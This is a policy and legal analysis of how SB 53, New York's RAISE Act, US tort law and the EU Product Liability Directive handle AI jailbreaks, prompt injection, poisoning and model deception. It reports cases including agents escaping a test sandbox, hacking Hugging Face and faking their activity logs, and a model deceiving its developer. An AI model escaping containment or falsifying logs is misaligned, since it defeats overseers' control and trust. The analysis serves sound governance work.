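SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table gives a hypothetical attack that might cause each one.

| Incident | Harm required | Invented example |
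|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | A thief strips the safeguards from a stolen model, and a buyer uses it to injure someone |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Harm on a very large scale | A jailbroken model gives expert help with a biological weapon |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A hospital's agent follows a hidden instruction and injures a patient |
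| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | A poisoned model falsifies the logs its developer relies on |

A single injury is enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable, so the law covers more than mass disasters. SB 53 does not define loss of control, however. An agent that obeys a stranger's email is arguably out of its user's control, but a developer could reply that the stranger was controlling it. Data poisoning also does not fit neatly under the rule on weights, because the attacker changes the weights only indirectly, through the developer's own training.

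The deception rule is the only one that requires no harm. It does not cover an ordinary jailbreak, in which the user deceives the model. But the rule does not depend on why the model deceives, so deception caused by a hidden instruction or a backdoor could still be a reportable incident.

California's legislative findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the definition of a critical safety incident uses neither label, so a company that blamed the whole event on a criminal would still have to report it. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

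### Who reports and who repairs

In California, the developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Deployers have no such duty, but Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal that members of the public can also use. A business whose agent followed a hidden instruction could therefore report the harm even if the developer has not noticed it.

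New York's normal deadline is 72 hours. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, that period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that waited to report until the end of a ten-day investigation, like Anthropic's into the espionage campaign, would meet California's normal deadline but probably miss New York's. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is much the same as California's.

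SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents, though its reporting rules do not require any repairs. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar framework requirement for large developers in New York. A company's duties after a safeguard fails therefore depend largely on what it has promised to do.

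SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company knew that a jailbreak could make its model give expert help with biological weapons, but kept telling the public that its safeguards prevented such help. The company might break this rule even if nobody had used the jailbreak and there was no incident to report.

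### The definition New York gave up

New York's legislature originally passed a broader duty. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists events that developers would have had to report even if no harm occurred, provided the events gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. A serious jailbreak could have qualified both as a failed safeguard and as misuse.

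Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law closer to California's. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's term "critical safety incident" and its definition. The changes made the law clearer for companies with users in both states, but removed the part that dealt most directly with jailbreaks.

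### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most jailbreaks that caused serious harm would have to qualify under the rule on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

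- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". In ordinary English, a material contribution has to make a real difference but need not be the main cause. If a terrorist jailbroke a model, got expert help from it with a biological weapon and killed 60 people, the terrorist would bear most of the blame, but the model would have contributed materially, so the developer would have to report the incident. If the model had only corrected the spelling in the terrorist's notes, the developer probably would not have to report it.

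The duty to report is less clear when a disaster is only partly averted. The statute requires a report of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but does not state whether that harm must itself reach the threshold. If police contained the weapon after three deaths, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk had never materialised. A regulator might answer that the risk had materialised and that luck had limited the harm.

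The definition has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Meta defended its AI agent on similar grounds after the Instagram takeovers.

The remaining exclusion is for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could use this exclusion if the information were in a textbook, but not if the only other source were a competitor's chatbot. SB 53 differs here from Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, because a weakness shared by the whole industry would still count under SB 53.

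The human supervision condition excludes many more jailbreaks. Suppose the attacker in the Mexican case had got into the water utility's control systems and seriously injured 100 people while directing Claude throughout. Read literally, the cyberattack provision would not apply, because a human had supervised the model. A regulator could argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful", but the statute also includes the word "intervention", which is a fairly good description of what a hacker does. The weapons provision has no such condition, so it could cover a jailbreak in which a person directed every step.

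With prompt injection, by contrast, it is easier to show that nobody was supervising the agent, because the user usually does not know that it is following someone else's instructions. But the usual harm is stolen data or a hijacked account, which is far below the $1 billion threshold. When hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts, for example, the average loss would have had to exceed $50,000 per account to pass it.

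### The espionage campaign and the Fable 5 bypass

The espionage campaign took place before SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic would probably not have had to report it even if both state laws had applied. There were no known deaths or injuries, and nobody stole Claude's weights. Claude exaggerated its findings, but it misled the hackers using it, not Anthropic.

The campaign would have counted as harm from a catastrophic risk only if the break-ins had caused more than $1 billion in loss or damage, or had killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. SB 53 includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets might count towards the $1 billion, although a company that still has its secrets could struggle to show that it had lost them. The hackers would also have had to leave Claude largely unsupervised, but they approved each escalation.

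It would be easier to show that Claude had contributed materially, since it did most of the tactical work. If the damage had been enormous, the duty to report could therefore have depended on how closely the hackers supervised Claude. This is a poor way to decide what officials need to hear about, because closer supervision by the hackers would not have made the victims any safer, and Claude's refusal training would have failed either way.

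SB 53 was in force when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. The researchers harmed no one and Fable 5 had not deceived Anthropic, so this was not a critical safety incident under the law. Anthropic would have had to report it if someone had used the technique in an unsupervised cyberattack that caused a catastrophe, or if Fable 5 had hidden its activity from Anthropic in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

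Even if Anthropic had learned of a more powerful jailbreak that made Fable 5 help anyone with any cyberattack, SB 53 would not have required the company to report it until disaster followed. Only Anthropic's voluntary promise to federal officials now covers such a case.

### How California has read the threshold

No outsider had jailbroken OpenAI's models when they broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, but California still had to decide whether the accident was a critical safety incident. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". This is the state's clearest public statement on where that threshold lies.

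California's AI law excludes evaluations only from its rule on deception, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exclusion that covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. An independent report later in August found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception outside the purpose of the test.

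There was therefore a reasonable argument for reporting the incident, though the state would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow testified before the report came out. If officials read the rule just as narrowly in future, an attack that made a model hide its actions might also go unreported.

### Reporting a bypass that has harmed nobody

The main argument for a high threshold is that officials can act only on reports they have time to read. Testers routinely jailbreak even well-protected models, so if developers had to report every success, the few dangerous ones would be hard to find. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Developers also need to know in advance which incidents to report, and Hochul complained that the original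 RAISE Act left this unclear. A government file of unrepaired jailbreaks would also attract hackers.

On the other hand, safety work in other industries relies heavily on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk fields collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's reporting system aims to track "severe or high-risk events". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would surely be high-risk before anyone used it. A report that first reaches officials after 50 people have been hurt comes too late to serve as a warning.

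California has already accepted part of this argument, since it requires developers to report a model's dangerous deception of them even if it has not yet caused harm. Such deception is alarming because the developer can no longer rely on its controls over the model. Nor can a developer rely on safeguards that any user can remove with a false story.

The burden of reporting is a good reason to exclude minor jailbreaks, but a weak reason to exclude serious ones, which should be much rarer. One possible limit is New York's original wording, which required the event to show a greater risk of critical harm. A state could also name the abilities it worries about most and require a report when a bypass unlocks them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would not require a report under such a rule, though someone other than the developer might need to check that judgement.

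States could also make some reports voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Companies may share more about near misses if they do not fear punishment, but those with something to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily.

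In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes wording that would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that these would include conduct that "could" get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", some near misses would count. But the proposal is aimed at breakouts like OpenAI's own and would not cover either Anthropic case, because customers already had access to both models.

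California may strengthen its rules. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended expanding safety incident reporting and giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The summary in the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not specify which additional incidents companies would report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

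### What California has published

Cal OES gives no figures on its reporting page, and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The annual summary may not settle this, because SB 53 requires the information to be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not learn how many incidents involved a jailbreak or an injected instruction. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies had broken the law by not reporting incidents or that nothing had reached the threshold. It would reveal little about how often safeguards had failed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment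 report on implementing SB 53, that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Federal proposals to copy or override the laws

The White House had already issued an executive order against state AI laws when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order sought to limit those laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

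Several later proposals would copy the state laws and override them. In June 2026 OpenAI called for this under the name "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its model included SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, which has since become law. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

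Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not make this conditional on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the states would still be unable to enforce their own.

Congress did not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. A federal reporting rule would not necessarily need to override California's, because SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict. A company could then follow one set of rules while California kept its own.

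## Who pays for the harm

The attacker is the obvious source of compensation, but victims can rarely collect money from a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous hacker. They may therefore sue the company whose AI system the attacker tricked. The company will probably reply that somebody else committed the crime, which is a much better defence under some liability rules than others.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

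Most US injury claims are for negligence. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes negligence as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent a harm. The claimant must also show that this failure was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning that the connection was close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

A later crime by someone else can break that connection. Suppose a driver carelessly knocks down a garden wall, and a week later a burglar walks through the gap and steals a television. A court might well decide that the driver owes the householder for the wall but not for the television. A security guard who forgot to lock the garden gate would have a weaker defence, because the guard's job was to keep burglars out.

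The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, has a rule for the guard's situation. If the risk of someone else's act made the defendant's conduct careless, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it was a crime.

Many AI safeguards resemble the locked gate. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests because they expect some users to make them. If a developer does this carelessly and a criminal takes advantage, the crime is what the safeguard was meant to prevent, so the criminal's involvement would not be a sufficient defense by itself. The developer could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, or that it owed the victim no duty of care.

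### The claims against Kia and Hyundai

US courts have recently had to decide whether carmakers are responsible for what thieves do with cars that are easy to steal. According to the allegations in the Sixth Circuit case *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025), Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars over a decade without engine immobilisers, which cost about $170 each and stop a car from starting without the right key. By 2015, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had one, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. People with little technical skill could steal a Kia or Hyundai without one in under 90 seconds.

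In two Ohio cases, teenagers stole these cars and crashed into other drivers, killing Matthew Moshi and seriously injuring Donald Strench. Strench and Moshi's estate sued the manufacturers. The trial court dismissed both cases, relying on Ohio decisions from 1964 and 1985 that owners who left their keys in the car were not liable for the thieves' accidents. The state's supreme court had not wanted to make every car owner an insurer against thieves' bad driving.

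In September 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claims about the cars' design and the lack of warnings. It reasoned that the test under Ohio law is what the particular defendant should have foreseen, and that a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product. US regulators had adopted an anti-theft standard more than 50 years earlier, citing evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents, so a jury could find that the companies knew, or should have known, that thefts would lead to crashes. The companies blamed an unprecedented social media craze, but the court said they did not have to foresee exactly how the accidents would happen.

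Judge Murphy dissented in part, arguing that the older decisions rested on a policy of not making people pay for thieves' driving, even if they could have foreseen it. Murphy also thought a federal court should not expand liability under Ohio law before Ohio's own courts had done so. The majority allowed the claims to go ahead but did not decide that the companies had to pay.

The law in other states is less clear. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit asked New York's highest court in June 2025 whether the manufacturers owed the state's cities a duty of reasonable care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the New York court not to create a duty to protect against other people's crimes just because those crimes were foreseeable. The case settled on 3 April 2026, apparently before the court answered.

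The Chamber's objection is serious for AI. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will foresee more kinds of misuse than one that hardly tests them, and making only the careful developer pay would be perverse. Ohio's rule partly avoids this because it also covers what a manufacturer should have known, so a developer there could not escape liability just by failing to look for misuse.

The difference between car owners and manufacturers also suggests how courts might treat deployers and providers. A small shop that installs a chatbot is a bit like the owner who leaves a key in the ignition, since it has no special knowledge of how people attack such systems. The provider is more like the carmaker. But a deployer might lose this protection if someone had warned it about the risk. In another Ohio case, a court refused to protect a dealership that had left an employee it knew was drunk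 around cars with the keys in them.

Insurers may bring some of these claims, because an insurer that pays for a customer's loss can often take over the customer's right to sue. Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*, reports that in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived insurers' claims over car thefts against the South Korean parent companies of Kia and Hyundai. A company that insures businesses against hacking might similarly sue an AI developer.

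### Whether a weak safeguard is a design defect

Product liability law distinguishes a mistake in making a product from a flaw in its design. A car that leaves the factory with a missing bolt has a manufacturing defect. If the design called for too few bolts, every car has a design defect. In Ohio, a design is defective if its foreseeable risks outweigh its benefits, and many states also expect the claimant to show that a safer design was practical.

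A weak safeguard against jailbreaks would normally be a question of design, but data poisoning might count as a manufacturing defect. The Sixth Circuit dismissed the manufacturing defect claims against Kia and Hyundai because the companies had built the cars as they intended. A developer does not intend its model to have a backdoor, so a victim of poisoning could argue that the model departed from its design.

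The claim that a cheaply bypassed safeguard is a design defect would rely on comparisons between developers. FAR.AI found that some models were far more expensive to jailbreak than others, which suggests that some companies used safer designs. The figures for immobilisers served the same purpose in the car cases.

A developer would have at least two good replies. One is that stronger safeguards make a model less useful. A car immobiliser still lets the owner drive, but Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 also blocked some harmless programming work. A court weighing risks against benefits would have to take those refusals into account.

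The other reply is that a better safeguard might not have stopped this particular attacker. A state-backed group could easily afford a more expensive jailbreak, so the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign might struggle to show that a safer design would have protected them. The argument would be much less convincing for the Instagram takeovers, because a working address check would have stopped those attackers, cost little and inconvenienced few honest users.

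A victim's claim might also fail because of the kind of loss involved. Many US courts do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which would be a problem for a business whose secrets an attacker had copied. It is also unsettled whether an AI system is a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law.

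A company's promises about its safeguards may help victims less than expected. Ohio allows claims over a product that does not match what its manufacturer said about it, but only if the claimant relied on the statement. An organisation that a hacker used Claude to attack probably never read Anthropic's description of its classifiers.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has a clearer rule on attacks by third parties. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or first put into service from 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

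Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to learn after release. The ability to learn would be relevant to a chatbot like Tay, which reportedly learned from the people who abused it.

The directive's preamble, in a text published by the Council of the European Union before the law was signed, states that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. It also states that a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe. A provider therefore could not avoid liability for prompt injection just by warning its customers about it.

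Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce what the company owes the victim. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose a stranger's hidden instruction made a home assistant turn off the heating in winter, and the pipes froze and burst. If the assistant was defective, the homeowner could recover the whole loss from its manufacturer, even if nobody found the stranger. The amount could fall if the homeowner was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update.

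In Ohio, by contrast, courts have since 2003 been able to divide damages in personal injury cases among those responsible. A victim there might be unable to collect the criminal's share from the manufacturer. Under the EU rule, the company bears the risk that the attacker never pays.

Compensating the victim does not release the attacker from liability. The directive preserves national rules on recovering money from others, so a company that has compensated the victim may be able to sue the attacker. Article 14 also lets a company that has paid seek a contribution from any other company liable for the same damage, such as the supplier of a defective model.

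### Jailbreaks and the limits of the directive

The directive applies less clearly to jailbreaks. Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which according to the preamble includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator stops concentrating. But in a passage about when courts should presume a defect, the preamble refers to use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Jailbreaking a system to commit a crime is predictable but not lawful.

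A developer could therefore argue that people are not entitled to expect a model to withstand criminals. The victim could reply that a safeguard that is easy to bypass is a cybersecurity vulnerability, and that the criminal was the kind of third party Article 13 covers. The dispute over misuse and failure would then be about whether there was a defect. Indirect prompt injection is a simpler case, because the user was doing something lawful when the assistant went wrong.

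The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless people use it only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

These limits would exclude the organisations hacked in the 2025 espionage campaign. They would probably also exclude Instagram users whose details the hackers only saw, though a user might have a claim if an attacker deleted their private photographs. The directive does not affect data protection law, which has its own rules on compensation.

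The new rules also do not apply to any of these incidents, because a 1985 directive still covers products already on the market before 9 December 2026. But under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as new from the time of the change, even if the change was made through a software update. A major retraining could therefore bring an older model under the new rules.

A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Proving that the company itself didn't know is not enough. This defence would seldom help with jailbreaks, since every developer knows about them, but it might help with a well-hidden backdoor. The victim could answer that the developer should have found the planted documents in its training data. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

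Victims of poisoning would otherwise struggle to prove their case, because outsiders cannot see a model's training data. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

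### Raine v. OpenAI

The user and the victim are sometimes the same person. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Reason (2025) listed it as one of two cases that could clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care.

In a lawsuit, the teenager's family alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, while OpenAI has pleaded misuse.

A company's defence that the user misused its system can be stronger when the user is the person harmed, because courts can often reduce compensation for a victim's own fault. But this defence is hard to apply to a young person in distress, since some safeguards exist to protect users in that state. The company's terms of use may not help it much either, because a rule against getting around the safeguards shows that the company expected some users to try.

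Similarly, the preamble to the EU directive includes children's foreseeable behaviour in reasonably foreseeable use, and Article 7 requires courts to consider the needs of the people a product is meant for. Under Article 15, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. A European court could still reduce compensation if it found the injured person at fault, but it could not reject a claim solely because that person had breached the company's terms.

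### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts someone. The EU directive also doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it does require a defect, whereas the tiger's owner is liable even if nothing was wrong with the cage.

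Porcaro would apply this rule to advanced AI by treating it as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Such activities remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro thinks AI models fit this description because their developers accept that no safeguard is perfect. The company hosting a model and the person using it might then each be liable for all of the harm.

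One advantage of strict liability is that judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research how good a safeguard should have been, which is difficult, as the disagreement over Fable 5 showed. Strict liability could also encourage developers to go beyond ordinary precautions, because they would save money whenever a further safeguard cost less than the harm it prevented. Under negligence, a developer that has already taken reasonable care has little legal reason to do more.

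Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supports a narrower version. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm asked senators to consider applying it where an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. Developers would then not have to pay for every embarrassing answer or stolen password.

### The case against it

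Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that has to pay for harm its customers cause with its model has a reason to stop selling access and offer the finished service itself.

Strict liability might fail to deter the worst harms because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A small developer would go bankrupt whether it owed $10 billion or $100 billion, so the risk of owing the larger amount would not make it any more careful. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could work out what to charge.

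Existing law is also a poor fit for most of these attacks. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. The doctrine would have suited the attack on the Monterrey water utility if the attacker had reached the control systems and made people ill, but courts would have to extend it to cover the thefts of government data in the same campaign.

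Strict liability would not automatically settle whether an attacker's crime relieves the developer of liability, either. The victim would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation, and a developer could argue that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. A new law would have to state whether such a crime does. It would also need something like California's requirement that the model contribute materially, or developers could end up paying for crimes to which their models added almost nothing.

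These objections are stronger against a general rule than against Ohm's version. The doctrine fits physical harm best, and victims of physical harm most need someone who can pay. For lesser harms, a rule that requires a defect seems fairer, because it distinguishes a developer with good safeguards from one that barely tried.

### The Senate proposal of September 2026

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for both makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

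Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had announced a bill the day before. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes. Roll Call described the bill as "upcoming", but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the same day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

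Separating design from deployment helps when both parties may be at fault, because a court could hold the attacker responsible for how the system was used and the developer responsible for how it was designed. In the espionage campaign, the operators deployed Claude to commit crimes, and the victims could separately ask whether Anthropic had designed its safeguards recklessly.

A claim that Anthropic was reckless would probably fail. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence. Anthropic's safeguards may have been inadequate, but it had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and was monitoring accounts, so it is hard to call the company reckless. The claim would be stronger against a developer that learned of an easy universal jailbreak and did nothing for months.

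Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu. That is closer to strict liability than to the bill as Roll Call described it, which would not make a company liable for carelessness alone. Victims might still have negligence claims under state law if the bill did not replace them. Ohm told the hearing that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support some cases.

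Criminal law is harder to use against a developer. Ohm pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Prosecutors could prove intent against someone who deliberately jailbreaks a model to break into a bank, but the developer did not intend the break-in. Intent is even harder to establish when an agent acts without any attacker. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

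The White House favours lawsuits over new rules, even though experts doubt that existing law covers rogue AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A House proposal would address part of this problem. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Most victims of jailbreaks are third parties, so they could gain more from the act than a developer's own customers.

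### What each rule would encourage developers to fix

Liability also affects which weaknesses a company repairs before anyone is hurt. The table gives the likely effect of each rule.

| Rule | What the victim has to show | What developers have most reason to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care | Well-known weaknesses that careful developers already guard against |
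| Design defect | The design's risks outweigh its benefits | Safeguards that are much easier to bypass than competitors' |
| EU directive | The product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect | Vulnerabilities that could injure people or damage their property |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | Anything that costs less to fix than the harm it would cause |
| Hawley's proposal | The developer designed the system recklessly | Serious weaknesses it already knows about |

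If liability depends on what a company knows, some developers might prefer not to receive reports of jailbreaks, because those reports could later serve as proof of recklessness. Negligence and design defect claims reduce the incentive to avoid reports, because they also depend on what a competent developer would have found.

Design defect law may protect victims poorly if it judges developers against their competitors. A developer can meet that standard by being no worse than the others, so if the whole industry had poor safeguards, victims would find it hard to point to a safer design. Strict liability does not depend on this comparison.

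These rules do little about a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers found before anyone suffered a loss. A company would fix the flaw to avoid future claims, but nobody could sue over the months the fix took.

### Open-weight models

The effect on open-weight models is harder to predict, because their developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker can also retrain a copy to remove the safeguards.

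The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that releases a model for research would probably qualify. A company that gives a model away to attract customers might not, because the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business.

If the directive does apply, the developer's best defence would be that the defect arose after release. Manufacturers normally lose this defence when they could have supplied a necessary security update and did not. But the preamble makes an exception when installing the update is beyond their control. The developer of an open-weight model cannot install updates on downloaded copies, so it could be less liable for failing to repair them.

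This would not excuse a weakness that was present at release. If a jailbreak written for an earlier version worked on the new model the day it came out, the defect already existed. A victim might also argue that the safeguards were defective because anyone could remove them. That argument could apply to almost every open-weight model, so a court that accepted it would come close to banning the commercial release of powerful open-weight models.

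Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a model and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A company that removed the safeguards and sold the result would therefore be liable for the defects it introduced. A criminal who removed them in private would not be a manufacturer, and the original developer might be the only party the victim could sue under the directive.

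Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a US proposal, apparently the AI LEAD Act, with a comparable rule. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous products, unless a substantial modification caused the harm. Deployers could be liable as developers if they made such a modification or intentionally misused the system. The exception would protect open-weight developers when someone retrained the model, but probably not when an attacker typed in a jailbreak.

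Pure strict liability would be the hardest rule for developers who release open weights. A company that runs its own model can limit what it may have to pay by watching for misuse, banning accounts and adding classifiers. A developer of open weights gives up all of these controls on release but could go on paying for years. Some would stop publishing their most capable models, which would hurt the researchers and small businesses that depend on them. That loss may be worth accepting for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much harder to justify for one whose worst likely use is writing more convincing scam emails.
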